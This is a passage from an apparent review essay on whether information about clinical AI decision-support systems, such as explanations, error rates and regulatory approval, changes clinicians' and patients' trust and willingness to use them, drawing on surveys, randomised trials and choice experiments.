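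The methods of the five positive studies matter more than the tally. In the Taiwanese study, physicians who found AI results easier to explain or understand were also more inclined to trust the AI and use it, but this is a link between two opinions held by the same person. The pathologists saw images on which the program had highlighted the areas behind its prediction, and about 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, while about 10% disagreed. People are not very good at reporting what changed their minds, and someone who has just seen a demonstration of explanations can guess which answer the researchers hope for. For the Spanish study, Rosenbacke and colleagues could not tell how many clinicians took part or how the researchers measured trust. They mention no randomised comparison group for any of the five, and they rated the risk of bias in all ten studies as moderate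 or worse.

The evidence from clinicians agrees in direction with the German experiment, but it cannot make up for that experiment's lack of clinicians. The pathologists said that explanations made a difference to them, which supports the idea only a little, though the opposite answer would have counted against it. The three null results in the next section show that clinicians don't always respond as students do.

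### What clinicians say builds their trust

In a larger body of work, researchers ask clinicians what would make them trust a system. Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, reviewed 27 studies and identified eight themes. Transparency belongs under process, while two other themes, clinical reliability and validation in varied settings, belong under performance. A fourth, training and familiarity, is one of the ways information reaches clinicians. Purpose had no theme of its own, which fits the finding that the English obstetricians and midwives were indifferent to who had built OxSys. The remaining themes, such as ease of use and the freedom to overrule the system, concern design more than disclosure.

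Of the 27 studies, 16 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and only one was a comparative evaluation. That one compared suggestions written by AI with suggestions written by people, not informed clinicians with uninformed ones. In one of the interview studies, nine physicians and a nurse practitioner in the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Hong Kong discussed a tool for choosing treatments for depression. Their trust depended partly on the training they had received, evidence from randomised trials, and whether other clinicians already used the tool. Use by other clinicians is closer to an endorsement than to information about the tool.

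Surveys also suggest that clinicians want this information. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, more than 87% of participants said it was important to know how much each input contributed to the model's recommendations. Knowing the model's uncertainty drew the most "strongly agree" answers, though the difference from the other items was not statistically significant. Participants cared significantly less about the mathematics behind the model, much as the Swedish breast radiologists cared less about the code than about the data. But the 87% figure measures how much clinicians value the information, not whether it makes them trust the system more. A clinician may want to know a system's uncertainty in order to decide when to ignore it, and would be right to trust it less after learning that the uncertainty is large.

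*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that Diprose and colleagues found physicians trusted a machine learning system more when they could understand and explain its logic. When physicians did not understand the logic behind the predictions, they did not trust them. Lee and See would expect this, but trust could also affect how well physicians feel they understand a system. A physician who already likes a system may read its explanations more charitably and feel that they make sense.

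Smith reports on a sepsis alert used in a hospital, the only account here of clinicians acting on a real alert with real patients. Its users were much more likely than clinicians in earlier studies to respond and decide whether the patient really had sepsis. The developers suggested that this was because they had told users which factors triggered the alert. They may be right, but they did not test the same alert without the explanation. They had also tried to avoid unnecessary alerts, and clinicians are more likely to respond when they get fewer alerts, whether or not the alerts are explained.

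### From trust to intention to use

Intention to use matters separately from trust, because a hospital that buys a system wants its staff to use it. The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Dingel, Kleine and colleagues (2024), *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners’ Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. It pooled the results of 17 studies of health professionals and found a correlation of .73 between trust and intention to use, and no other predictor had a stronger correlation with intention to use.

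The analysis is based on the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, which explains people's intention to use a tool by four beliefs. Intention correlated with believing that the tool would help them do their job (.66), that it would be easy to use (.55), that people who matter to them think they should use it (.66) and that the organisation would support them (.66). Anxiety (−.41) and perceived risk (−.21) correlated with weaker intentions.

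A statement about performance would be most likely to change how well clinicians expect a system to perform. The correlations don't test whether publishing a good error rate would also make them keener to use it, because they relate one belief to another and leave out where the beliefs came from. A doctor may expect good performance because of a validation study, a sales pitch or a colleague's story. Colleagues' views correlated with intention to use a system as strongly as expected performance did, so a hospital might do as well by winning over a respected consultant as by printing a label.

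The .73 correlation is itself weaker evidence than it looks. Trust and intention were both measured by questionnaire, and people tend to answer consistently. A nurse who is enthusiastic about technology might give 4 out of 5 to every question about trust and intention, while one who dislikes it gives 2 to everything. Their trust and intention scores would be perfectly correlated even if trust had no effect on intention. If general enthusiasm accounted for 73% of the variation in trust scores and 73% of the variation in intention scores, and nothing else connected the two, the correlation between them would be exactly .73. Raising a nurse's trust by giving her better information would then not change her intention to use the system.

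Researchers' definitions of trust and intention to use can also overlap. Some count willingness to use a system as a measure of trust, and the Taiwanese survey in the review of explanations treated intention to use as its indicator of trust. When the questions about trust and intention have nearly the same meaning, a high correlation between the answers is to be expected.

Clinicians who sincerely intend to use a system may still not use it, for the practical reasons Lee and See gave. "Use" is also an odd word for an alert that runs in the background, because the alert fires whatever the nurse intends and she can decide only how to respond.

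Information might increase use by raising trust and, through it, intention to use the system. The German experiment found a correlation of .367 between explanation and trust, and the meta-analysis found one of .73 between trust and intention. If information affected intention only through trust, and both figures applied to the same clinicians, the correlation between receiving an explanation and intending to use the system would be .367 × .73, or about .27. If, for illustration, intention correlated at .5 with actual use, the correlation between explanation and use would be about .13. If half of all clinicians used the system, that would mean about 57% of those who got the explanation used it, compared with 43% of those who did not.

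Any hospital would welcome a difference that size, but the first figure comes from students, the second is a correlation that may not be causal, and the third is invented. An experiment could replace all three with a single measurement by giving the information to a randomly chosen group of clinicians, withholding it from the rest, and counting logins or responses in each group.

### Satisfaction

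Of the three outcomes, the evidence of an effect is weakest for satisfaction, meaning how content a user is with a system. Satisfaction can easily differ from trust. A nurse might trust a sepsis alert but resent it for interrupting her medication round, or she might like a well-designed screen but doubt the scores it shows.

Ackerhans and colleagues measured trust and threat but not satisfaction. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose their ten studies because the studies measured trust, and Dingel and colleagues examined intention. Researchers have more often recorded whether clinicians like the information itself than whether they are satisfied with the system. For example, the Dutch interviewees preferred the first page of Model Facts, and the stroke therapists preferred explanations based on examples. A nurse who reads an accurate label stating that one alert in seven is right could be pleased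 with the label but less pleased with the alert than before. If a hospital asked about her "satisfaction" without saying with what, it could mistake her praise for the label for praise of the system.

### Twenty-eight studies and eleven

The widest count of evidence on trust comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 57 explicitly measured trust. In 28, people reported higher trust, more confidence or greater willingness to adopt the system. In 11, trust matched the AI's competence, for instance because clinicians relied more on its correct outputs. In ten, trust did not match its competence, such as when clinicians accepted wrong advice or dismissed alerts. Five reported neutral or mixed effects.

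Some of the 28 studies found that people trusted an AI system simply because it was useful, so not all of them show that disclosure raised trust. Strong and colleagues note that trust tended to grow when systems offered clear explanations, feedback on their performance, or visual and numerical outputs. This supports the idea that information about process and performance can raise reported trust, although the studies in the review differed too much to calculate an average effect.

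The gap between 28 and 11 also does not mean that trust was misplaced in the other 17 studies. A study can fall into more than one category, and many studies could not test whether trust was deserved. Self-report was the most common measure, used in 41 of the 57 studies. Only 17 recorded behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI, and only 6 used a calibration metric, which compares people's trust or reliance with whether the AI was right. A questionnaire can show that trust went up, but judging whether it should have also requires the correct answers to the cases.

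Even the 11 favourable studies need careful reading. Only 6 studies in the whole set used a calibration metric, so at least 5 of the 11 must have inferred well-placed trust from something else, such as better diagnostic accuracy. But accuracy can improve without well-placed trust. If an AI is right nine times in ten and its users are right seven times in ten, users who accept everything it recommends will become more accurate, but they will also repeat all its mistakes. Strong and colleagues therefore warn against treating a rise in reported trust, or in willingness to use a system, as evidence that clinicians rely on it appropriately.

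## When does information leave trust unchanged or lower it?

In three experiments with practising clinicians, information about an AI system did not raise trust. American primary care physicians who read a longer description of a tool rated it about the same as those who read a shorter one. Telehealth clinicians gave lower trust ratings to an AI that displayed its error rates than to a scoring rule they already knew. Dutch radiologists understood a lung cancer system better after a tutorial but trusted it no more, and some trusted it less after using it. A clinician who learns that a system often makes mistakes ought to trust it less, so lower trust is not always a bad result.

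### Ten sentences instead of five

Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, surveyed 420 family and internal medicine physicians in the United States between May 2023 and January 2024. Each physician read about a 33-year-old woman. In one version she had symptoms of depression, and the physician had to decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant. In the other she had symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the decision was whether to refer her for assessment. The physicians then read about MedAssist, an invented AI tool, and saw its recommendation. A computer randomised the physicians at each step.

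Some physicians read five sentences about how the hospital used MedAssist, how to operate it, and which patient records it took into account. Others read ten sentences that also covered where developers had built and trained the tool, what data they had used, and its AUC. Because both groups read a description, the trial can't show how physicians would have rated a tool they knew nothing about.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) predicted in the trial's protocol, *Understanding Physician’s Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, that fuller disclosure would improve the attitudes of physicians with experience of AI and have no effect, or a negative one, on those of other physicians. The results did not match this prediction. The table gives the effects on three five-point ratings.

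| Rating | More information | Prior exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| I am confident in this decision | +0.144 (not significant) | +0.042 (not significant) |
| MedAssist made me more confident | −0.024 (not significant) | +0.274 |
| MedAssist improved the patient's care | +0.040 (not significant) | +0.350 |

The 0.144 was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for having tested three ratings. It also concerns the physicians' confidence in their own decision, not in the tool. Judging by the published p-values, the trial could rule out a gain of more than about a quarter of a point on the two ratings of what MedAssist contributed. The German students' trust rose by half a point when they saw an explanation, and an effect that large would have been obvious here. The extra sentences also did not change the physicians' trust in the tool's consistency or their willingness to use it.

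Physicians deciding about a prescription trusted MedAssist's consistency 0.211 points less than those deciding about a referral, perhaps because a drug seemed riskier than an appointment. This exploratory result suggests that the questionnaire could detect differences in trust and that the physicians were not simply giving the same answer throughout.

Kim and colleagues counted physicians as exposed to AI if they had used it in research or practice, or called themselves quite or extremely familiar with it. Compared with other physicians, this group thought MedAssist had helped them more, but they did not trust it more or show more willingness to use it. Kim and colleagues recommend training based on this finding. But the study did not randomise physicians to exposure, and those who like AI are more likely to have tried it, so the difference may reflect existing differences between the groups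 rather than an effect of exposure.

Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, found that the amount of information did not affect what the same 420 physicians decided either, but the recommendation did. Among physicians who had not considered the patient a good candidate for treatment or referral, 66.7% chose to treat or refer when MedAssist recommended it, compared with 18.2% when it did not, a difference of about 48 percentage points. Some of them had probably started out undecided, since the protocol grouped neutral answers with disagreement. When asked whether they would have decided differently without MedAssist, 26.7% of those it had advised to treat or refer said yes, compared with 6.1% of the others, a gap of only 21 points. Physicians seem to have underestimated, or been reluctant to admit, how much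 the tool had influenced them.

### Error rates beside a familiar score

A clinician on a video call cannot swab a patient's throat to test for strep, a bacterial infection that calls for antibiotics. Many instead use the Modified Centor Score, which adds up points for age, fever, swollen glands in the neck, pus on the tonsils and the absence of a cough. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared this score with a mock-up of an AI that supposedly read smartphone photographs of the throat. The researchers wrote the mock-up's answers, all of which were correct.

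The 121 participants were physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each judged four patients with the Centor score, then four others with the AI. Half the patients in each set had strep. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three displays. The first gave the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values beside those of the rapid strep test. The second showed how much features such as redness and enlarged tonsils contributed to the AI's answer. The third showed similar past cases, along with some with the opposite diagnosis.

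| Support | Strep cases identified | Strep-free cases identified | All answers correct | Strep-free cases sent for a test | Trust (1–7) | Understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 42% | 30% | 4.95 | 5.20 |
| AI with performance figures | 62% | 77% | 69% | 45% | 4.65 | 4.68 |
| AI with feature contributions | 60% | 65% | 63% | 51% | 4.62 | 4.97 |
| AI with similar cases | 62% | 90% | 76% | 40% | 4.82 | 4.82 |

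After adjusting for each clinician's earlier ratings, trust was 0.41 points lower with the performance figures than with the Centor score, and 0.24 points lower with the feature contributions. The similar cases made no significant difference to trust. Yet clinicians judged far more patients correctly with any of the three AI displays than with the Centor score.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. For the patients who had strep, the Centor score gave a likelihood of 11% to 17%, and a clinician who sees a 17% chance of strep will reasonably answer "negative". The AI labelled these patients "positive" and was always right, so almost any clinician who followed it would have done better, whatever error rates the display showed.

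A more serious problem with the trust result is that no participant saw the AI's answer without supporting information. The 0.41-point gap therefore compares an unfamiliar AI that displayed its performance with a familiar rule, and does not isolate the effect of the performance figures on trust. Only the comparison among the three AI displays bears on the figures themselves, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly. A bare AI prediction might have scored lower than all three, in which case the figures would have raised trust.

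### A tutorial and seven lung scans

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) measured trust in the same system before and after participants learned about it. Twenty doctors from seven Dutch hospitals, most of them radiologists, looked for lung nodules, small spots on a scan that may be early cancer. The AI marked nodules, classified each as benign or malignant, and gave its confidence as a predictive value.

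All 20 doctors first took a tutorial using three scans, which showed an obvious cancer, false alarms and nodules the system had missed. Half of them also answered four questions about what the system could do and received feedback. Each doctor then assessed seven more scans, first alone and then with the AI's findings. For half the doctors, the screen also listed each nodule's diameter, solidity, margins and location.

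The tutorial raised the doctors' average score on 11 questions about the system's abilities and weaknesses from 5.7 to 8.6, and the extra questions and feedback made no detectable difference. Trust, measured with 12 statements on a five-point scale, did not change significantly after either tutorial. After the seven scans, it had fallen significantly among the doctors who saw the nodules' characteristics, but not among those who didn't.

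Some of the doctors said this was because they had noticed that the system gave different malignancy estimates for nodules that looked alike and had the same listed characteristics. These inconsistencies were easier to miss without the list.

Despite the drop in trust, Ewals and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often doctors changed an assessment after seeing the AI's findings. Across all 140 assessments, the number with correct follow-up advice rose slightly, from 94 to 100. The doctors also mostly became more confident in their own assessments, including some who disagreed with the AI.

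### Why the results differ

Much of the strep result probably comes from the choice of comparator. Gomez and colleagues point out that clinicians know the Centor score well and that the American College of Physicians endorses it. Clinicians can also rate advice lower simply because they think it comes from a machine. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, but told them that some of the advice came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, though physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Similarly, in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026), patients trusted a doctor who used a risk calculator more than one who used AI.

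The content of the information should matter too, because performance figures can reassure or alarm. A primary care doctor interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026) felt reassured after a briefing that reported high sensitivity. The Dutch radiologists saw much less favorable figures. The stated chance that the system was right was 38% when it was highly confident that a nodule was malignant, and 25% when its confidence was low. Such figures give clinicians reason to trust the warnings less.

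The performance figures can't account for the drop in trust among radiologists, because both groups saw them and only one lost trust. The groups differed in whether they saw the list of nodule characteristics. Alarming figures are also unlikely to explain the result of the strep study, because the researchers chose values they expected clinicians to find acceptable. In the Stanford trial, the only performance figure was an AUC, and learning a hospital tool's AUC and origin gives a physician little reason to change her mind about it.

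Whether accurate information should raise or lower clinicians' trust also depends on how much they trusted the system beforehand. Suppose a system deserves a trust rating of 3 out of 5. Ten radiologists start at 2 and ten start at 4, and a good tutorial brings all of them to 3. All twenty now trust the system appropriately, but the average is still 3, so a researcher who compares averages will report no effect. The Dutch result could conceal a similar pattern. Clinicians do seem to differ in their initial trust. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute care, found that 47% of surveyed clinicians agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. In the same survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases trust, but the Stanford trial and the Dutch tutorials show that this belief poorly predicts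 what happens when clinicians actually get more information.

People also weigh their trust in a system against their trust in themselves. *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation* (2024), a study of an irregular heart rhythm, concluded that cardiologists tended to go with their own experience when they disagreed with the model. It suggested that learning that the model was more accurate might not have been enough to sway them. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that operators with high self-confidence preferred manual control.

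Kim and colleagues also suggest that their null result arose because overburdened physicians don't benefit immediately from additional information. That may be true on a busy ward, but five extra sentences add little burden to a survey of 10 to 15 minutes. In an experiment with patients, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), the content of a label for a heart device did not significantly affect whether people felt overloaded. There is better evidence that clinicians find some information hard to interpret, however short it is. The Dutch radiologists had trouble with the predictive values, and the strep clinicians gave their lowest ratings for understanding to the AI with performance figures.

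The Dutch study's main weakness is its small sample. It was designed to detect a difference in trust of 2.5 standard deviations, which is very large. The German students' gain from an explanation was about 0.8 standard deviations, and a comparison of ten radiologists with ten others would miss a difference of that size about 60% of the time. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the two tutorials, or the two kinds of output, lead to the same trust or the same use of the system. The Stanford trial was large enough for its null result to be taken seriously.

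All three studies measured trust with questionnaires, and clinicians' ratings often did not match their behaviour. Clinicians in the strep study trusted the AI less than the Centor score but followed the AI's advice more. In another X-ray experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube and colleagues, 2023), annotated AI advice led to the highest diagnostic accuracy but had little effect on physicians' confidence. But the weakness of questionnaires doesn't account for the Stanford result, because the extra information also left the physicians' decisions unchanged.

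Experience with a system may matter more than any description of it. Cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) described trust as developing gradually, through consistent performance, onboarding and concrete cases. The Dutch radiologists went through a short version of that process and found the performance inconsistent, so experience can reduce trust as well as build it.

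### When a fall in trust is a success

Lee and See wanted information to make trust more appropriate, so a fall in trust is a success when it brings a clinician's expectations closer to what the system can do. For example, a nurse on the low-risk ward might believe that half of all sepsis alerts are correct. If the hospital tells her that the true figure is one in seven and her trust drops, she now has a more accurate view of the alert.

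Whether patients benefit depends on how she responds. If she checks each flagged patient before calling a doctor, she avoids much needless treatment, but if she stops responding to the alert, she ignores its warnings for the 80% of septic patients it catches. Only one in seven flagged patients has sepsis, but that is seven times the average rate, so they are worth checking. Her lower trust is accurate in both cases, but in the second it leads to a worse outcome than her earlier overconfidence might have.

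A fall in trust is also a bad outcome if the clinician's trust was about right or too low before, or if she loses trust for a reason unrelated to how well the system works. The Dutch study shows how hard this can be to judge. Ewals and colleagues thought the radiologists' loss of trust might be appropriate, because the model's performance may well have been inconsistent. But the participants were judging the model partly by a list of nodule characteristics, and they didn't know that two expert radiologists, not the model, had written it. The model may or may not have had a sound basis for distinguishing between two nodules that looked alike on that list.

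In the strep study, lower trust led to more unnecessary testing. Clinicians recommended a test for 45% of strep-free patients when they saw the AI's performance figures, compared with 30% when they used the Centor score. That is 15 more unnecessary trips for a swab per 100 strep-free patients. A real system would make mistakes, so some extra testing could be prudent. Gomez and colleagues included only correct advice to keep the study short, which made any loss of trust look like a failure. They acknowledge that a real algorithm's mistakes could impair clinicians' performance.

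A better test is to give clinicians the same kind of information about a good system and a bad one. If the information works, it should raise trust in the good system and lower it in the bad one. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, reports that explanations often raised trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, though not in every study. It also found that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, so a clinician can judge a system's overall quality fairly well and still follow its incorrect recommendations.

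Researchers also need to measure trust in a way that they can compare with the system's accuracy. Nobody can say whether a trust rating of 4 out of 5 is too high for an alert that is right one time in seven. If researchers instead ask a nurse how many of the next 100 alerts she expects to be correct, they can check her answer against the true figure of about 14. They also need her estimate from before she received the information, and estimates from a similar group of nurses who didn't receive it.

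Ratings alone would not show how advice affects clinicians' decisions. In *Do as AI say*, inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse whether they believed it came from an AI or a person, and the radiologists who rated the AI's advice lower were not clearly less likely to be misled by it. A study therefore has to include cases where the system is wrong and record the clinician's decision before and after seeing its advice. An earlier version of the review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together.

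In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a small Japanese study, ten physicians each worked through 20 cases. In 123 of the 200 answers, they trusted the AI when it was right or doubted it when it was wrong. They made the right diagnosis in 54.5% of those cases and 20.8% of the rest. Their overall accuracy of 41.5% was no better than the 46% of ten physicians in a control group, so attending to trust case by case did not by itself improve their diagnoses. To test disclosure in the same way, researchers would give only one group the system's error rates and compare how often each group's trust matched the AI's correctness.

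## Which kind of information moves trust most?

In Kim and colleagues' trial, physicians got either all of the extra facts about MedAssist or none of them, and the package had no detectable effect on trust. Perhaps none of the facts mattered, or perhaps their effects cancelled out, for example if a respectable AUC raised trust by 0.2 points and an unfamiliar place of origin lowered it by 0.2. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities because it didn't test the facts separately. If the package had raised trust, it would have been just as hard to tell which facts were responsible.

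To find out which kind of information changes trust most, researchers have to vary each kind separately. In a factorial experiment with two elements, one group reads neither, one reads only about process, one reads only about performance, and one reads both. The effect of the performance statement is the difference between the two groups that saw it and the two that didn't. Half the people on each side of that comparison also read about process, so process can't account for the difference. Conjoint experiments, also called discrete choice experiments, vary the features of a description separately too, but participants see two descriptions side by side and pick one. Over thousands of choices, researchers can calculate how much each feature raised the chance that participants picked a description, averaged over the other features.

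Most experiments that vary performance alongside other elements recruited patients or members of the public. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, found 27 studies that used choice experiments on health AI, and only 7 of them sampled health professionals. Lay results may not carry over to clinicians, because a patient decides whether to accept a device and can rarely check its output, while a clinician uses a system repeatedly, compares it with her own judgment and answers for the result. Patients also already leave medical decisions to somebody else, as *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* points out, whereas a system that gives no reasons changes the physician's position as the decision maker. Some information that may reassure patients, such as a promise that a doctor will check the AI's result, has no equivalent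 for clinicians because they do the checking.

### Labels for a heart monitor

For *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (January 2026), Xuan Zhu and colleagues wrote labels for an imaginary smartwatch and phone app that detects atrial fibrillation. They varied eight elements, each in two versions. Of the 256 possible labels, they used 32, selected so that the effect of one element could not be confused with the joint effect of any two others. Each of 340 US patients rated four labels, one at a time, on five-point scales. In another part of the survey, the same patients chose between two labels 16 times.

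The first two columns of figures are odds ratios from the ratings. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the chance that patients picked a device as the one they would trust more. Results marked "ns" were not statistically significant.

| What differed between labels | Trust in results | Intention to use | Picked as more trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rather than low accuracy | 1.48 | 1.59 | +16.6 |
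| Regulatory approval mentioned | 1.26 (ns) | 1.73 | +19.3 |
| Oversight by a health care provider mentioned | 1.21 (ns) | 1.47 | +15.5 |
| Endorsement by medical experts mentioned | 1.30 | 1.17 (ns) | +7.3 |
| Added value over usual care mentioned | 0.83 (ns) | 0.99 (ns) | +14.1 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing rather than opt out | 1.07 (ns) | 1.03 (ns) | +9.0 |
| External rather than internal validation | 1.06 (ns) | 0.97 (ns) | +2.8 |
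| Proactive rather than reactive safety checks | 1.08 (ns) | 0.93 (ns) | +0.1 (ns) |

An odds ratio above 1 means the element made higher ratings more likely. For example, a patient with a two-in-three chance of agreeing that she would trust the less accurate device's results has odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.48 gives 2.96 to 1, or a chance of about 75%. If she had the same starting chance of wanting to use the device, the odds ratio of 1.73 for regulatory approval would raise it to about 78%.

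Performance was the only element that clearly raised both ratings, but every label gave either a good or a poor accuracy figure. So the 1.48 shows that patients respond sensibly to the size of the figure. The study didn't test whether printing a figure raises trust compared with leaving it out, which a hospital would want to know before deciding whether to issue a label.

The effect of purpose is harder to judge because every label carried the same sentence about what the watch was for. Of the elements that varied, added value comes closest to purpose because it gives a reason to want the device, though a claim to improve on usual care is partly a claim about performance. The paper's abstract lists added value among the elements that increased trust and intention to use, but it had a clear effect only in the paired choices, not in either rating.

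One likely reason for the discrepancy is that people notice a missing line more easily when they compare two labels than when they read only one. Another is that Zhu and colleagues calculated the odds ratios for trust and intention while holding constant how credible and helpful patients had found the label. Mentioning added value had made the label more credible (an odds ratio of 1.35), so if credibility leads to trust, the calculation removed that part of the effect. The same adjustment probably shrank the figures for performance and approval too. A nurse usually gets a description of the one alert her hospital has bought, which resembles the ratings more than the choices. A purchasing committee comparing two products is closer to the choices.

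Approval also made patients less inclined to seek a second opinion (0.63). It affected intention at least as much as the accuracy figures did, even though it reveals little about how a device works or how often it errs. This is an example of judging by category, which Lee and See described, and it could make people check less.

High accuracy raised the chance that a device was the more trusted one by 22 points among patients with high health literacy and by 11 points among those with low literacy. If the effect keeps growing with health literacy, performance figures should matter more to clinicians than to the average patient, although regulatory approval showed almost the same pattern.

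### A rash and a photo booth

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger choice experiment with 3,000 US adults. Respondents imagined going to a medical facility with a rash, where a booth would photograph it and an AI would make an initial diagnosis. Each person compared six pairs of visits that differed at random in six features, chose one visit from each pair, and rated their trust in both diagnoses. The trust ratings closely followed the choices. These are the effects on the chance of choosing a visit, in percentage points:

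- AI better than a specialist, compared with AI worse than a general practitioner: +32.5
- AI about as good as a specialist, with the same comparison: +24.8
- AI about as good as a general practitioner, with the same comparison: +19.1
- a clinician present: +18.4
- training data representative of the US population, compared with no information about the data: +11.9
- FDA approval: +11.1
- certification by the Mayo Clinic: +11.1
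- certification by the local hospital: +7.8

Performance has by far the largest effect, but much of its lead comes from the lowest level, an AI that does worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly install. The difference between an AI that matches a general practitioner and one that beats a specialist is 13.4 points, which is less than the effect of having a clinician in the room and only slightly more than that of representative data or FDA approval. How important a feature looks depends on how far the researchers let it vary, a problem Zhang and colleagues also describe in other choice experiments. In one, accuracy ran from 60% to 100% while the time to a diagnosis ran only from 0 to 30 minutes.

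Respondents favored AI trained on representative data but, oddly, treated an AI whose developers had used a disproportionately white, male and wealthy dataset no differently from one whose training data was not described. They may have assumed the worst when they got no information, or may not have seen why the skew mattered for a rash. It could matter a great deal, since diagnostic accuracy in dermatology differs between skin tones. Either way, developers would gain by disclosing representative data and lose nothing by disclosing skewed data.

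Local certification had the smallest effect of the three kinds of approval, and people responded more to the better-known names. Yet of the three, only a local check can show whether a system works on a hospital's own patients, and Bracic and colleagues suggest that it may be the most relevant to individual patients.

### What clinicians choose

Performance leads less clearly in the experiments with clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Hendrix, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) compares it with process most directly. American primary care providers chose between imaginary AI products that varied in sensitivity and specificity, in how understandable the AI's decisions were, and in how diverse its training data was. Effectiveness mattered most, according to a review by Zhang and colleagues, but in the review's table it came first in only three of the seven studies of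 professionals. Among 362 clinicians in Ghana choosing between decision-support apps, effectiveness came last, and the way the app interacted with them came first.

The 114 German radiologists surveyed by von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, cared more about saving time than about finding more anomalies. The survey offered only tools that performed as well as a radiologist or better, which helps to explain this result. Von Wedel and Hagist had dropped worse-performing tools because the experts who tested the survey avoided them whatever else they offered. Clinicians may require adequate performance first, then choose among the systems that meet this requirement based on convenience. The kind of company that supplied the tool made no significant difference.

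Information about process mattered to 82 radiation oncology professionals in Australia. Lewandowska, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning*, found that they preferred systems that explained their reasoning, even briefly, to a "black box". They valued saving time most and also wanted more precise outlines of the organs. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless rank accuracy first in this study, because respondents would have given up 111 minutes per patient to avoid a system less precise than manual work.

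In all of these studies, clinicians said which system they would rather have. Their answers don't measure how much they trust a particular system after learning something about it. Someone who prefers the more accurate of two tools may not trust either.

How much clinicians say they value explanations depends on whether they must give up accuracy to get them. Diprose and colleagues found that 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them to accept lower accuracy in return. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads heart tracings, found that most clinicians did not need to know how an algorithm reached its decision as long as its accuracy was high. A few disagreed, partly because an explanation might expose an algorithm's weaknesses. Lay evidence is also divided. *Toward trustworthy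 healthcare AI* reports that 86% to 92% of members of UK citizens' juries chose accuracy over explainability in health care, while dermatology patients gave explainability slightly more weight than accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%).

The evidence for explanations is weaker in doctors' behaviour than in their opinions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients on a screen. Seeing an AI's suggested dose changed what they prescribed, but adding a simple explanation of which factors had led to the suggestion did not increase its influence. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more influenced by them than the others.

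### Seeing the system succeed and fail

Clinicians also learn about an AI's performance by watching it. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues compared this kind of learning with explanations in two preregistered online experiments with a total of 1,511 lay participants. Participants read about couples who had met through speed dating and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. One group saw which factors the model weighed most in general, another saw which had mattered for that couple, and a third got no explanation. After every answer, half of each group also learned what the couple had decided.

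Ahn and colleagues measured trust by behaviour, using the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 60% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the AI and 1 if they adopt its answer. Under the definitions used here, this weight measures reliance rather than trust, so enthusiasm is less likely to inflate it than questionnaire answers.

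Neither kind of explanation reliably raised the weight people gave to the AI. Seeing the outcomes raised it more, and more consistently, but people's predictions improved only modestly. Some participants who saw the outcomes moved past the AI's estimate, and others moved in the opposite direction from its advice. They were especially likely to contradict the AI after following it on a case where their own first guess had been better.

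The experiment varied both the subject of the information and its form. The explanations described the model's process, while the feedback let participants experience its performance. No group simply read the model's accuracy. Earlier studies that Ahn and colleagues review suggest that both stated and observed accuracy affect lay people's trust, and do so more than the confidence the model attaches to each answer. So feedback's advantage may come as much from being about performance as from being experienced directly.

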